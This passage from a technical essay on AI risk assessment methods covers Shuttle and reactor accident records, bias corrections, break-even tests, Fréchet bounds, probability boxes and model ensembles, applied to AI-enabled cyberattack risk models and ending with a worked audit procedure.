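Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, then removed what those two accidents had revealed about booster failures and debris strikes. The remainder represents the risk that a detailed assessment could have found from the causes people understood at the time. The risk in hindsight was about five times this figure before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, and about three times before the 87th.

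Both figures in the comparison come from a model. Nobody made the detailed assessment before the 25th flight, so Benjamin and colleagues reconstructed it by substituting modern estimates for the two causes. The hindsight figures may be somewhat high, since a constant risk of 1 in 12 would leave only about a 12 percent chance of 24 successful flights before Challenger was lost. But a cause that never destroyed a Shuttle could be missing from both figures, which would make the ratio of five too low.

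Benjamin and colleagues combined this result with the records of unmanned rockets to suggest an allowance for unknown and underestimated causes, stated as a multiple of the known risk:

| Allowance | Total risk | Main conditions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same as known risk | At least 125 flights, and the risk has leveled off | All the programs |
| About 1 | Twice | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety comes first | Delta |
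| About 2 | 3 times | Moderate time pressure, or a new technology with safety still first | Atlas |
| About 4 | 5 times | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | Up to 10 times | Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure | Molniya and Soyuz |

These categories are based on a handful of programs, and the evidence for the second row is inconsistent. Benjamin and colleagues found almost no difference between total and known risk when Delta first flew. But the allowances are much larger than analysts might guess. In the earlier example with three listed pathways, a leak term of 0.03 added an amount equal to about half the known risk, whereas the Shuttle's ratio would add four times the known risk.

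A company rushing to release a new kind of AI system seems to belong in one of the last two rows. If its assessment found a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster from known causes, the total would be 1 to 2 percent. Any AI developer would find it hard to qualify for the row with no allowance. In the rocket programs, the risk halved after about 40 flights because engineers fixed each problem and flew a similar vehicle again. AI developers often replace a model within months.

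### Core damage in models and in the world

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated that a US reactor would melt its core once in 20,000 years of operation. El-Shanawany counted three severe accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times that rate. The study's rate implies 0.75 accidents over that period and about a 4 percent chance of three or more. Two had occurred by 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate, though calculating a rate just after an accident overstates the rate.

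Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of the gap to causes outside the study. Three Mile Island became a meltdown mainly because the control room had poor diagnostic equipment, a factor the study had not included. Chernobyl's operators made errors of a kind that no risk analysis covered at the time. Only Fukushima came from a known kind of risk, and one such accident in 15,000 years is close to the prediction.

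Current models give about the same average as the 1975 study, although they also include fires and earthquakes, which that study did not quantify. According to Siu and colleagues, recent estimates from US plants range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a mean of 1 in 20,000. Estimates from world accident statistics range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The highest estimate comes from counting Fukushima's three meltdowns as independent accidents and dividing by the operating years of similar reactors only.

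George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, objected to using such statistics for decisions about present plants. The calculation treats past and present reactors as *exchangeable*, meaning that nothing relevant distinguishes one from another. *Beware of the Assumptions* (Apostolakis, 2014) uses the US presidency as a counterexample. Four presidents were assassinated in 211 years, an annual risk of 1.9 percent, or 48 times a firefighter's, but nobody thinks a modern president with modern protection faces that risk. Regulators likewise required better training and equipment after Three Mile Island, and new defenses against floods and earthquakes after Fukushima.

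The objection is right about the frequency of accidents at present plants, but it doesn't fully resolve whether the models leave things out. Engineers can always fix the cause of the last accident and add it to the model. If every accident stops counting once they have done so, no record could ever count against the method. A test for omissions should therefore compare risk assessments rather than reactors, by counting how often a new assessment missed an important cause. Siu and colleagues themselves accept that a large gap can usefully prompt analysts to reexamine their models.

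The US record also provides less evidence against current models than the world figures suggest. It contains one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true rate had been one accident per 20,000 reactor-years throughout, the chance of at least one accident would have been about 17 percent. Siu and colleagues also report that component failure rates in the models generally agree with operating data, so any large error in the total is more likely to come from missing causes or dependence than from the failure rates of pumps and valves.

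### Testing AI risk models against incidents

AI risk models can be checked against fewer outcomes than nuclear ones, and AI systems change faster than reactors. Exchangeability fails here too, but past experience may understate the risk, because a newer AI model may be capable of harm that its predecessor was not. Reactors, by contrast, got safer after each accident.

*Backtesting*, or checking a model's predictions against data it did not use, is still possible for harms that happen often. For example, Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts ten times the usual damage from cyberattacks and yearly losses don't change, that is strong evidence against the model. One of their own models predicts many more double-extortion attacks per criminal group, in which criminals encrypt a victim's data and also threaten to publish it, once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench. Murray and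 colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to see.

Such a test can be hard to interpret because AI capabilities and attacks are changing at the same time, and an increase in attacks may have other causes. Security firms also see only the attacks that somebody detects. A correct total might also hide errors that cancel, such as an estimate of the number of attackers that is three times too high and an estimate of their success rate that is a third of the true value.

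Analysts can therefore learn more by checking individual steps. Suppose they have records of 100 attempts at each of the six steps in the chain, and each step was estimated at 0.75 when its true probability is 0.80. The observed success rate for one step has a standard error of four points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. If the attempts are independent, pooling all 600 reduces the standard error to 1.6 points, which is small enough to make the bias clear.

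Murray and colleagues would also like to register predictions before *uplift studies*, experiments that compare how people perform with and without AI. This would test whether their models correctly predict how much AI helps, but not estimates of how many people will attempt an attack or what damage they will do.

Short-term questions can test the experts in the same way. An analyst might ask how many ransomware attacks a given agency will report next quarter, or how a new AI model will score on a benchmark, and know the answers within months. Adding more experts doesn't replace adding more questions. If ten experts answer the same 20 questions and one surprising event throws off all their answers, the analyst learns much less than from 200 independent answers.

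Nobody knows how well accuracy on such questions carries over to estimates of a permanent loss of human control. An expert's bias can also change as the field changes. Someone who underestimated AI progress for two years may have overreacted and overestimate it now, in which case a correction fitted to the old record would make the new estimates worse.

### Three falsified estimates out of twelve

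The planted errors in SaferAI's cyberattack model tested the review process instead of the forecasts. The reviewer objected to all three, but knew in advance that some values might be false. The falsified best guesses were also far from the originals:

| Step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | A little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining higher permissions | 70% | 90% | A little high |
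| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for attackers |

The reviewer caught all three errors, which is consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a long-run catch rate as low as 37 percent for such errors. Murray and colleagues published the reviewer's comments on only these three steps, so readers can't tell how often the reviewer also objected to values that nobody had changed.

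We can learn almost nothing about small biases from this result. The original range for running malicious code was 20 to 90 percent, so no reviewer could reasonably object to a best guess of 45 percent instead of 50. Yet if twelve steps each had a true probability of 0.80 and an estimate of 0.75, the estimated overall probability would be 54 percent too low. The reviewer's 60 percent for the first step was still ten points above the original estimate. The reviewer may have honestly disagreed with that estimate, or the false figure may have pulled the answer upward.

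A more informative check would use many reviewers and a model with no obvious mistakes. The researchers could send half of the reviewers the original model and the other half a version with every probability five percentage points lower, then compare the totals after review. If the gap between the two groups' totals remained, review would not be correcting shared bias.

### Correcting the same bias twice

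Analysts with several corrections available may apply more than one to the same error. Suppose past totals from six-step chains were too low by a factor of 1.47 because assessors had entered 0.75 for steps that should have been 0.80. An analyst can either raise each step to 0.80 or multiply the total by 1.47. Either method raises the total from 0.178, which is 32 percent too low, to the correct value of 0.262. Doing both gives 0.385, which is 47 percent too high.

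This mistake is easy to make with an allowance for unknown causes, because the Shuttle ratio covers underestimated causes as well as unknown ones. Suppose an assessment puts the known risk at 1 in 1,000. One analyst widens the ranges, which doubles the mean, and a second adds a leak term for unknown causes equal to the new figure, for a total of 4 in 1,000. If a third then applies the Shuttle's factor of five, the total becomes 20 in 1,000. That factor was a correction to assessments without the other two adjustments, and applying it alone to the original estimate would have given 5 in 1,000.

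Different people may also correct for the same problem without telling one another. Experts may raise their estimates because tests often fail to draw out an AI model's full abilities. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to include a safety margin that allows for the same problem, so a company that applies the whole margin to the total of those experts' estimates counts the problem twice.

The wording of a question can itself include a correction. Murray and colleagues' instructions to their language model include "Historically you have been overconfident." An analyst who later widens the model's ranges should use a factor measured from answers it gave under those same instructions. The instructions also include a reminder at every step that AI errors make an attacker more likely to fail. That may be true, but it could lower all the estimates together, and a general correction for AI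 pessimism afterward would hide where the bias came from.

The safest order is to correct each component estimate first, for biases with a known source, and recalculate the total. The analyst then corrects past assessments in the same way and compares their corrected totals with what happened. Only the remaining gap should be used to adjust the new total. If the corrected past totals are still half of what experience shows, the new total should be doubled, even if the uncorrected past totals were five times too low.

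## Testing whether the total can be relied on

An assessor who has corrected every known bias still can't tell how much unknown bias remains, but can work out how much it would take to change the decision. Suppose a developer will add an expensive safeguard if the probability of the six-step outcome is above 0.25. If every step has a probability of 0.75, the total is 0.178, so the developer would not add the safeguard.

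### Robust, precise and agreed

A total is *robust* for a decision if the decision stays the same under every plausible bias and dependence in the inputs. An assessor who calls a total robust therefore has to name the decision and list the biases. The total of 0.178 may be robust for a threshold of 0.50 but not for one of 0.20. The estimate for every step would have to be 14 percentage points too low for the true total to reach 0.50, but only 1.5 points too low for it to reach 0.20. Jackson and colleagues likewise note that the same risk model can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. Setting a limit on acceptable risk may require cautious upper estimates, while rough estimates may be enough to decide which safeguard to work on first.

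A precise total can fail this test. If the assessor gives each step a range of 0.74 to 0.76, the total is between 0.164 and 0.193, well below 0.25, but the true value of 0.80 at each step gives a total above 0.25. A total with a very wide range, such as one in a million to one in a thousand, can still pass if the limit is one in a hundred. No better estimate is needed in that case, because the whole range is below the limit.

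Even a correct total can be unreliable if small changes in the estimates would reverse the decision. An assessor who entered the true 0.80 at every step would get 0.262 and add the safeguard, but lowering each estimate by 0.6 percentage points would lead them to leave it out.

Ten experts who all say 0.75 may have read the same report, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation of the estimate. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the EU's food safety agency, treats agreement as useful for judging uncertainty but not sufficient by itself.

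### The bias that would reverse the decision

The *break-even test* starts from the decision and works backward to the bias that would change it. For a chain of $n$ steps with an estimated total $\hat{T}$ and a decision threshold $t$, the true probabilities would have to exceed the estimates by a shared ratio of

$$r = \left(\frac{t}{\hat{T}}\right)^{1/n}$$

In the example, $r$ is $(0.25/0.178)^{1/6} = 1.058$, which turns 0.75 into 0.794. A rise of 4.4 points per step is enough to reverse the decision. The fewer steps share the bias, the larger it has to be:

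| Steps that are too low | True probability needed at each | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.794 | 4.4 |
| Four | 0.817 | 6.7 |
| Two | 0.889 | 13.9 |
| One | more than 1 | impossible |

No error in a single step could reverse the decision, because raising any one step's probability to 1 would bring the total only to 0.237. When all the steps share the same error, a smaller error is enough to reverse the decision in a longer chain. If the assessor had reached the same total of 0.178 by multiplying twenty steps, a shared error of 1.7 percent would reverse it.

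Medical statisticians use a similar test for treatment recommendations. A *network meta-analysis* combines trials of several treatments, so researchers can compare two treatments that no trial has tested against each other. In *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, Caldwell, Ades and Dias (2016) asked how large the bias in the evidence would have to be to change the recommendation, and what the new recommendation would be. In *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta-analysis*, Phillippo, Dias and Ades (2018) point out that the usual ratings of each study's risk of bias don't indicate whether the bias would affect the recommendation. They calculate the smallest change in the data that would change it.

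Caldwell's team took the comparisons between treatments one at a time, which in the six-step chain would miss a shared bias.

The next step is to check whether the evidence rules out a bias of 4.4 points. Suppose the assessor has records of 600 attempts, 100 at each step, and 75 percent of them succeeded. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average success rate runs from 71.5 to 78.5 percent, which excludes 79.4 percent (75 plus 4.4). If those attempts resemble the ones in the assessment, a shared bias that large is unlikely. With only 200 attempts, the interval would reach 81 percent, and the assessor could not rule out that bias.

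Checking the average is enough here because six numbers with a given average have their largest product when they are all equal. If the true probabilities average less than 0.794, the total is below 0.25, even if some steps are badly underestimated.

For steps without records, the assessor can compare the break-even bias with biases that psychologists have measured. An expert who shifts each answer one-tenth of the way toward 0.50 will report a belief of 0.78 as 0.75. That error alone is about two-thirds of the 4.4-point break-even bias.

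### Bounds without assumptions about dependence

The break-even test changes the estimates but still multiplies them, which is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps or the steps are independent. If an assessor knows the separate probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$ but not how the events are related, the total can be anywhere within the *Fréchet bounds*:

$$\max\big(0,\; p_1 + \cdots + p_n - (n-1)\big) \;\leq\; P(\text{all}) \;\leq\; \min(p_1, \ldots, p_n)$$

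$$\max(p_1, \ldots, p_n) \;\leq\; P(\text{at least one}) \;\leq\; \min(1,\; p_1 + \cdots + p_n)$$

The upper limit in the first line holds because a combination of events can't be more likely than its least likely member. The lower limit is another form of the sum of doubts from safety cases. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can narrow these bounds without information about the dependence between the events (see Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004, *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*).

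The paper applies the bounds to a standard example, a tank that a pump fills with compressed air. The tank bursts if it is defective, if the relay that controls the pump sticks, or if the pressure switch and the emergency shutoff both fail. In a million uses, the tank is defective 5 times, the relay sticks 30 times and the pressure switch fails 100 times. The three parts of the shutoff fail 30, 30 and 100 times.

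| Assumption about dependence | Bursts per million uses |
|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 35 |
| Nothing known about how the pressure switch and shutoff are related | 35 to 135 |
| Nothing known about any of the failures | 30 to 135 |

The second row keeps the assumption that a tank defect is independent of everything else. The true figure could be nearly four times the one that assumes full independence, but at most 14 percent below it. Almost all of the difference comes from the AND gate. The pressure switch and the shutoff fail together about once in 60 million uses if their failures are independent, but once in 10,000 if the shutoff fails every time the pressure switch does. An engineer with time to investigate only one thing should therefore look for a cause that could disable both devices.

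Partial knowledge can greatly narrow the bounds. When Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues assumed a mild correlation between the pressure switch and the shutoff, the range shrank to between 34.99 and 35.04, even though they assumed nothing about the relay's relationship to either.

### Why conditional probabilities don't need these bounds

Fréchet bounds apply to *unconditional* probabilities, which describe how likely each event is regardless of whether the others happen. In the earlier example with skilled and unskilled attackers, each of the two steps had an unconditional probability of 0.6, so the probability that both succeed is between 0.2 and 0.6. Multiplying 0.6 by the second step's conditional probability, 0.75, gave the exact answer, 0.45. An assessor who instead put 0.6 and 0.75 into the formula for the bounds would get a range of 0.35 to 0.60, and would report uncertainty that the conditional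 probability had already removed.

If the six figures of 0.75 in the six-step chain are correct conditional probabilities, the total is 0.178. If they are unconditional, the total could be anywhere from 0 to 0.75. The lower limit rises to 0.178 if success at the earlier steps never makes a later step less likely. An assessor who isn't sure which kind the experts meant should ask them before refining the numbers.

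### Bounds on whole distributions

Scott Ferson and his colleagues extended the same approach to quantities such as the damage from an attack. The analyst draws two cumulative probability curves and assumes only that the true curve lies between them, instead of choosing one distribution. The pair is called a *probability box*, and calculating with such boxes is called *probability bounds analysis*.

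Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, derive the box for a quantity whose distribution has a single peak when the analyst knows only its minimum, maximum and most likely value. For the earlier attack, with a most likely damage of 5 million dollars and a range of 1 million to 100 million, the box implies only that the mean is between 3 million and 52.5 million. The PERT formula gives about 20 million, but that precision comes from the assumed shape of the curve, not from the expert.

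Dependence between quantities can matter just as much. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) multiplies two lognormal quantities with medians of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of about 10 and 20 percent of their means. A simulation that treats them as independent gives a 6.5 percent chance that the product exceeds 14. Without any assumption about dependence, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 25 percent.

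An analyst who tries different correlations will not find that upper limit. If the two quantities always rise and fall together, the chance is only about 13 percent. The worst case pairs the highest values of each quantity with moderately high values of the other, so that as many products as possible just exceed 14. Raising a common correlation from zero is still a useful first check on a long list of factors.

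### When the bounds are too wide

A range of 0 to 0.75 is no help to a developer with a threshold of 0.25. The mathematician Robert Williamson, whom Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues quote, conceded that such bounds "can rapidly become quite loose". He thought this showed the danger of assuming independence to get a single answer. The width of the range shows how much the single answer depended on that assumption, but the developer still has to decide whether the risk exceeds the threshold.

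Model size is another problem. Guarro (2014) says in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis* that a method combining intervals with probabilities is practical only for fairly simple models, not for the large ones that engineers now use. Calculating the narrowest possible bounds can be extremely slow for a big fault tree, although somewhat wider bounds are quick to compute. Current AI risk models have around ten factors, which is small enough to compute either kind of bounds.

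Wide bounds can also be enough to make a decision. In the chatbot example, the chance that a user gets dangerous instructions is 0.006 if the model's compliance and the filter's failures are independent, and between 0 and 0.06 if nothing is known about how they are related. These bounds are enough for a developer who could accept one successful misuse in ten requests, but one who could accept only one in a hundred has to find out whether the requests the model complies with also tend to produce answers that the filter misses. Testing the filter only on answers from a model that has complied would settle this, because it would measure the probability that the filter fails given that the model complies.

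Ferson and EFSA disagree about what to do when the bounds don't settle the decision. Ferson argues that an analyst's personal beliefs should not enter the main calculation of a public health risk, and that the analyst should instead put objective limits on what is unknown. EFSA prefers probabilities, including subjective ones, because decision-makers need to know how likely different outcomes are.

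For AI risks, this disagreement is smaller than it looks, because with so few records the limits of an interval are usually expert judgments too. *Whereof one cannot speak* says the result is guaranteed to contain the truth only if the model is right and the inputs lie within their limits, and overconfident experts set limits that are too narrow. The paper also suggests using bounds to check the quality of an ordinary probabilistic analysis, which seems the best use for them here. Unless the bounds fall entirely on one side of the threshold, somebody has to judge how strong the dependence is.

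### Checks from outside the model

Bounds and break-even tests both rely on the assessor's original breakdown of the problem. Breaking it down differently provides a separate check, especially if errors affect the new total in a different way. The six-step chain divides an attack into stages, but a second team could divide the attackers into groups. Suppose the team estimates that 20 percent of attackers are experts, who succeed 70 percent of the time, and that the rest succeed 15 percent of the time. The total is then $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.15 = 0.26$.

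That total is a weighted average, so a shared bias doesn't compound. If both success rates are five points too low, so is the total. The same error at every step of the chain lowers its total by 8.4 points. The gap between 0.178 and 0.26 doesn't show which team is wrong, but someone has to explain the gap because the two figures lead to opposite decisions.

Estimating the complement, the probability that the outcome does not happen, takes less work. It has to be estimated separately, because subtracting the original estimates from 100 percent checks nothing. If each of six steps has a probability of 0.75, then out of 100 attempts, about 25 fail at the first step, 19 at the second, and 14, 11, 8 and 6 at the remaining four. About 18 succeed. Experts who find 0.75 reasonable for each step may object that far fewer attempts would fail at the first two. Since listing ways to fail tends to lower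 the total and listing ways to succeed tends to raise it, the assessor should ask for both. If both lead to totals on the same side of the threshold, the decision is safer than either answer alone would suggest.

A *top-down* estimate starts from how often whole systems of a similar kind have failed. According to Guarro, forecasts based on the failure rates of individual parts have typically understated the chance that a launch vehicle will fail, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The forecasts used generic data from parts that had not gone through the vibration, shock and heat of a launch, and the factors meant to adjust for these conditions varied greatly between sources. A range for a whole rocket is much easier to defend. Guarro suggests a 1 to 10 percent chance of failure per mission for a typical medium or heavy vehicle certified by the US government.

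Some analysts therefore begin with the rocket's overall failure rate and divide it among the parts. This gives them a realistic total, but they can no longer use the overall rate to check their estimates for the parts, because they chose those estimates to match it. Many different divisions would match it equally well.

Guarro shows that the same evidence can give different answers depending on whether the assessor sets a starting assumption for each component or for the whole system. In his example, a system fails if either of its two components fails, and in ten tests one component fails once and the other never fails. If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely for each component, the updated probability of system failure averages 24 percent. If the assessor instead makes this assumption about the system as a whole, it averages 17 percent. The two assumptions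 represent different beliefs, although both appear to assume no prior knowledge.

An assessor who treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each of six steps in a chain gets an average total of 1 in 64, if the uncertainties are independent. Applying the same assumption directly to the total gives an average of 1 in 2. An assessor with little information about the steps should therefore check what the chosen ranges imply for the total before relying on the ranges or the total.

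### Several models, and when their agreement means little

Participants in the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe largely agreed that AI risk assessment will need many models instead of one unified model. Jackson and colleagues recommend *ensembles*, sets of models with somewhat different structures or inputs. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already use them. Similar totals across the models increase confidence in the total, while differences help identify the assumptions that matter most.

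Agreement about rankings can be useful even when the totals differ. Two models might estimate annual damage at $50 million and $500 million, but rank three safeguards in the same order by how much damage they prevent. A developer can use that ranking to choose a safeguard, but can't use the totals to show that the damage is below $100 million.

Combining the models into one figure is harder. In weather forecasting, weighting each model by how well it has predicted has produced well-calibrated forecasts. Nobody can score models of an AI catastrophe that way. Ferson notes that some risk analysts think it makes no sense to average theories that can't both be true, and that the weights sometimes amount to counting each theory's supporters. An average can also hide a disagreement. Totals of 0.05 and 0.45 average 0.25, the developer's threshold, even though each model alone leads to a clear decision.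 The developer should see both figures as well as the average.

Agreement between models is weak evidence if they are likely to be wrong together. Suppose that $n$ models have errors of the same typical size, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two. Averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging this number of independent models would:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

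With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth slightly less than two.

The correlation is hard to measure without outcomes, but an assessor can list what the models have in common. Two research groups may have used the same incident database, consulted the same few experts, relied on the same benchmark or prompted the same language model for estimates. One may also have copied the other's list of steps. Jackson and colleagues suggest building models from shared parts, such as a common catalogue of attackers' methods, to make them easier to compare and to avoid duplicated work. This conflicts somewhat with their case for ensembles, since an error in a shared part affects every model that uses it. A sensible compromise is to share definitions and formats but have separate teams supply the estimates and at least some of the structure.

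Models can also agree because they leave out the same things. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, since each covers only a fraction of the possible scenarios. If five such models gave similar totals, that would be good evidence that the risk is at least that high, but not evidence against a higher risk.

### An audit of the six-step total

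The following procedure combines these tests in an order that another person can retrace. The records in the example are invented.

1. **Write down the decision and its threshold before calculating the total.** This is the decision-maker's job, not the assessor's. Here, the developer will add the safeguard if the probability is above 0.25.

2. **Record where each estimate came from.** The record should include the conditions the estimate assumes, the evidence behind it and the other estimates that share its source. Here, all six are conditional on the earlier steps. A panel of experts supplied the first four, and incident records supplied the last two.

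3. **Find the break-even bias for all the estimates together and for each group with a common source.** It is 4.4 points for all six steps, 6.7 for the panel's four and 13.9 for the two from incident records.

4. **Estimate the largest plausible bias in each group, using evidence that did not produce the estimates.** On 200 similar questions, events to which the panel had given a 75 percent chance happened 79 percent of the time. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from 73 to 85 percent. For the last two steps, a separate database contains 400 attempts with a 75 percent success rate, which is consistent with a true rate of 71 to 79 percent.

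5. **Recalculate the total with these biases, moving each group together.** Correcting the panel's estimates to 0.79 raises the total to 0.219. With both groups at the low ends of their ranges the total is 0.14, and with both at the high ends it is 0.33. Each range has a 95 percent confidence level, so both should contain the truth at least 90 percent of the time, however their errors are related.

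6. **Test any doubtful assumption about dependence.** Suppose the incident records for the sixth step turn out to include attackers who had failed at the fifth. The chance that both steps succeed is then between 0.50 and 0.75 instead of 0.5625. With the panel's original estimates, the total is between 0.158 and 0.237, so this mistake alone would not change the decision. With the panel's estimates corrected to 0.79, the total could be as high as 0.29.

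7. **Compare the total with at least one estimate from outside the model, and list what the two share.** The team that divided attackers into groups got 0.26. It used some of the same incident records but not the same panel.

8. **Report the thresholds for which the conclusion holds, together with whatever remains unquantified.** The total is not robust for a threshold of 0.25. If the sixth step's records are sound, it is robust for thresholds above 0.33 or below 0.14.

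The developer can now look for better evidence or add the safeguard anyway. Better evidence would be expensive, and the safeguard may cost less. If the panel's events keep happening 79 percent of the time and the last two steps really are at 0.75, ruling out a panel bias of 6.7 points would take about 900 past questions instead of 200.

The last item follows EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, which calls for a clear statement of the quantified result and a separate description of the uncertainties the analysis could not quantify. The description matters because the 0.14 and 0.33 depend on assumptions about everything the assessor left out. The main assumption here is that the panel's record on past questions applies to the new ones.

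A reviewer should be able to reproduce every figure from the written record and substitute other biases for the ones the assessor judged plausible. The choice of biases is the easiest part to manipulate, since an assessor who lists only small ones can make almost any total look robust. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants did not want the same organization to help a developer with a risk model and later audit it. Participants also wanted new evidence, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, to trigger a review. If the assessor has recorded which estimates depend on which assumptions, the reviewer can recheck only the estimates that the new evidence affects.

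None of these steps can show that the chain includes every route to the outcome. The assessor can calculate how probable a missing route would have to be to bring the combined probability to 0.25. If the original total of 0.178 is right, an independent second route would need a probability of about 9 percent. If the corrected total of 0.219 is right, 4 percent would be enough. But the calculation doesn't show whether such a route exists, and a second team may overlook it for the same reasons as the first. An allowance for unknown causes can raise the total, but that allowance is another estimate that may be biased. Discovering a new route can only raise the probability, so it could overturn a finding that the risk is below the threshold but not a finding that it is above.
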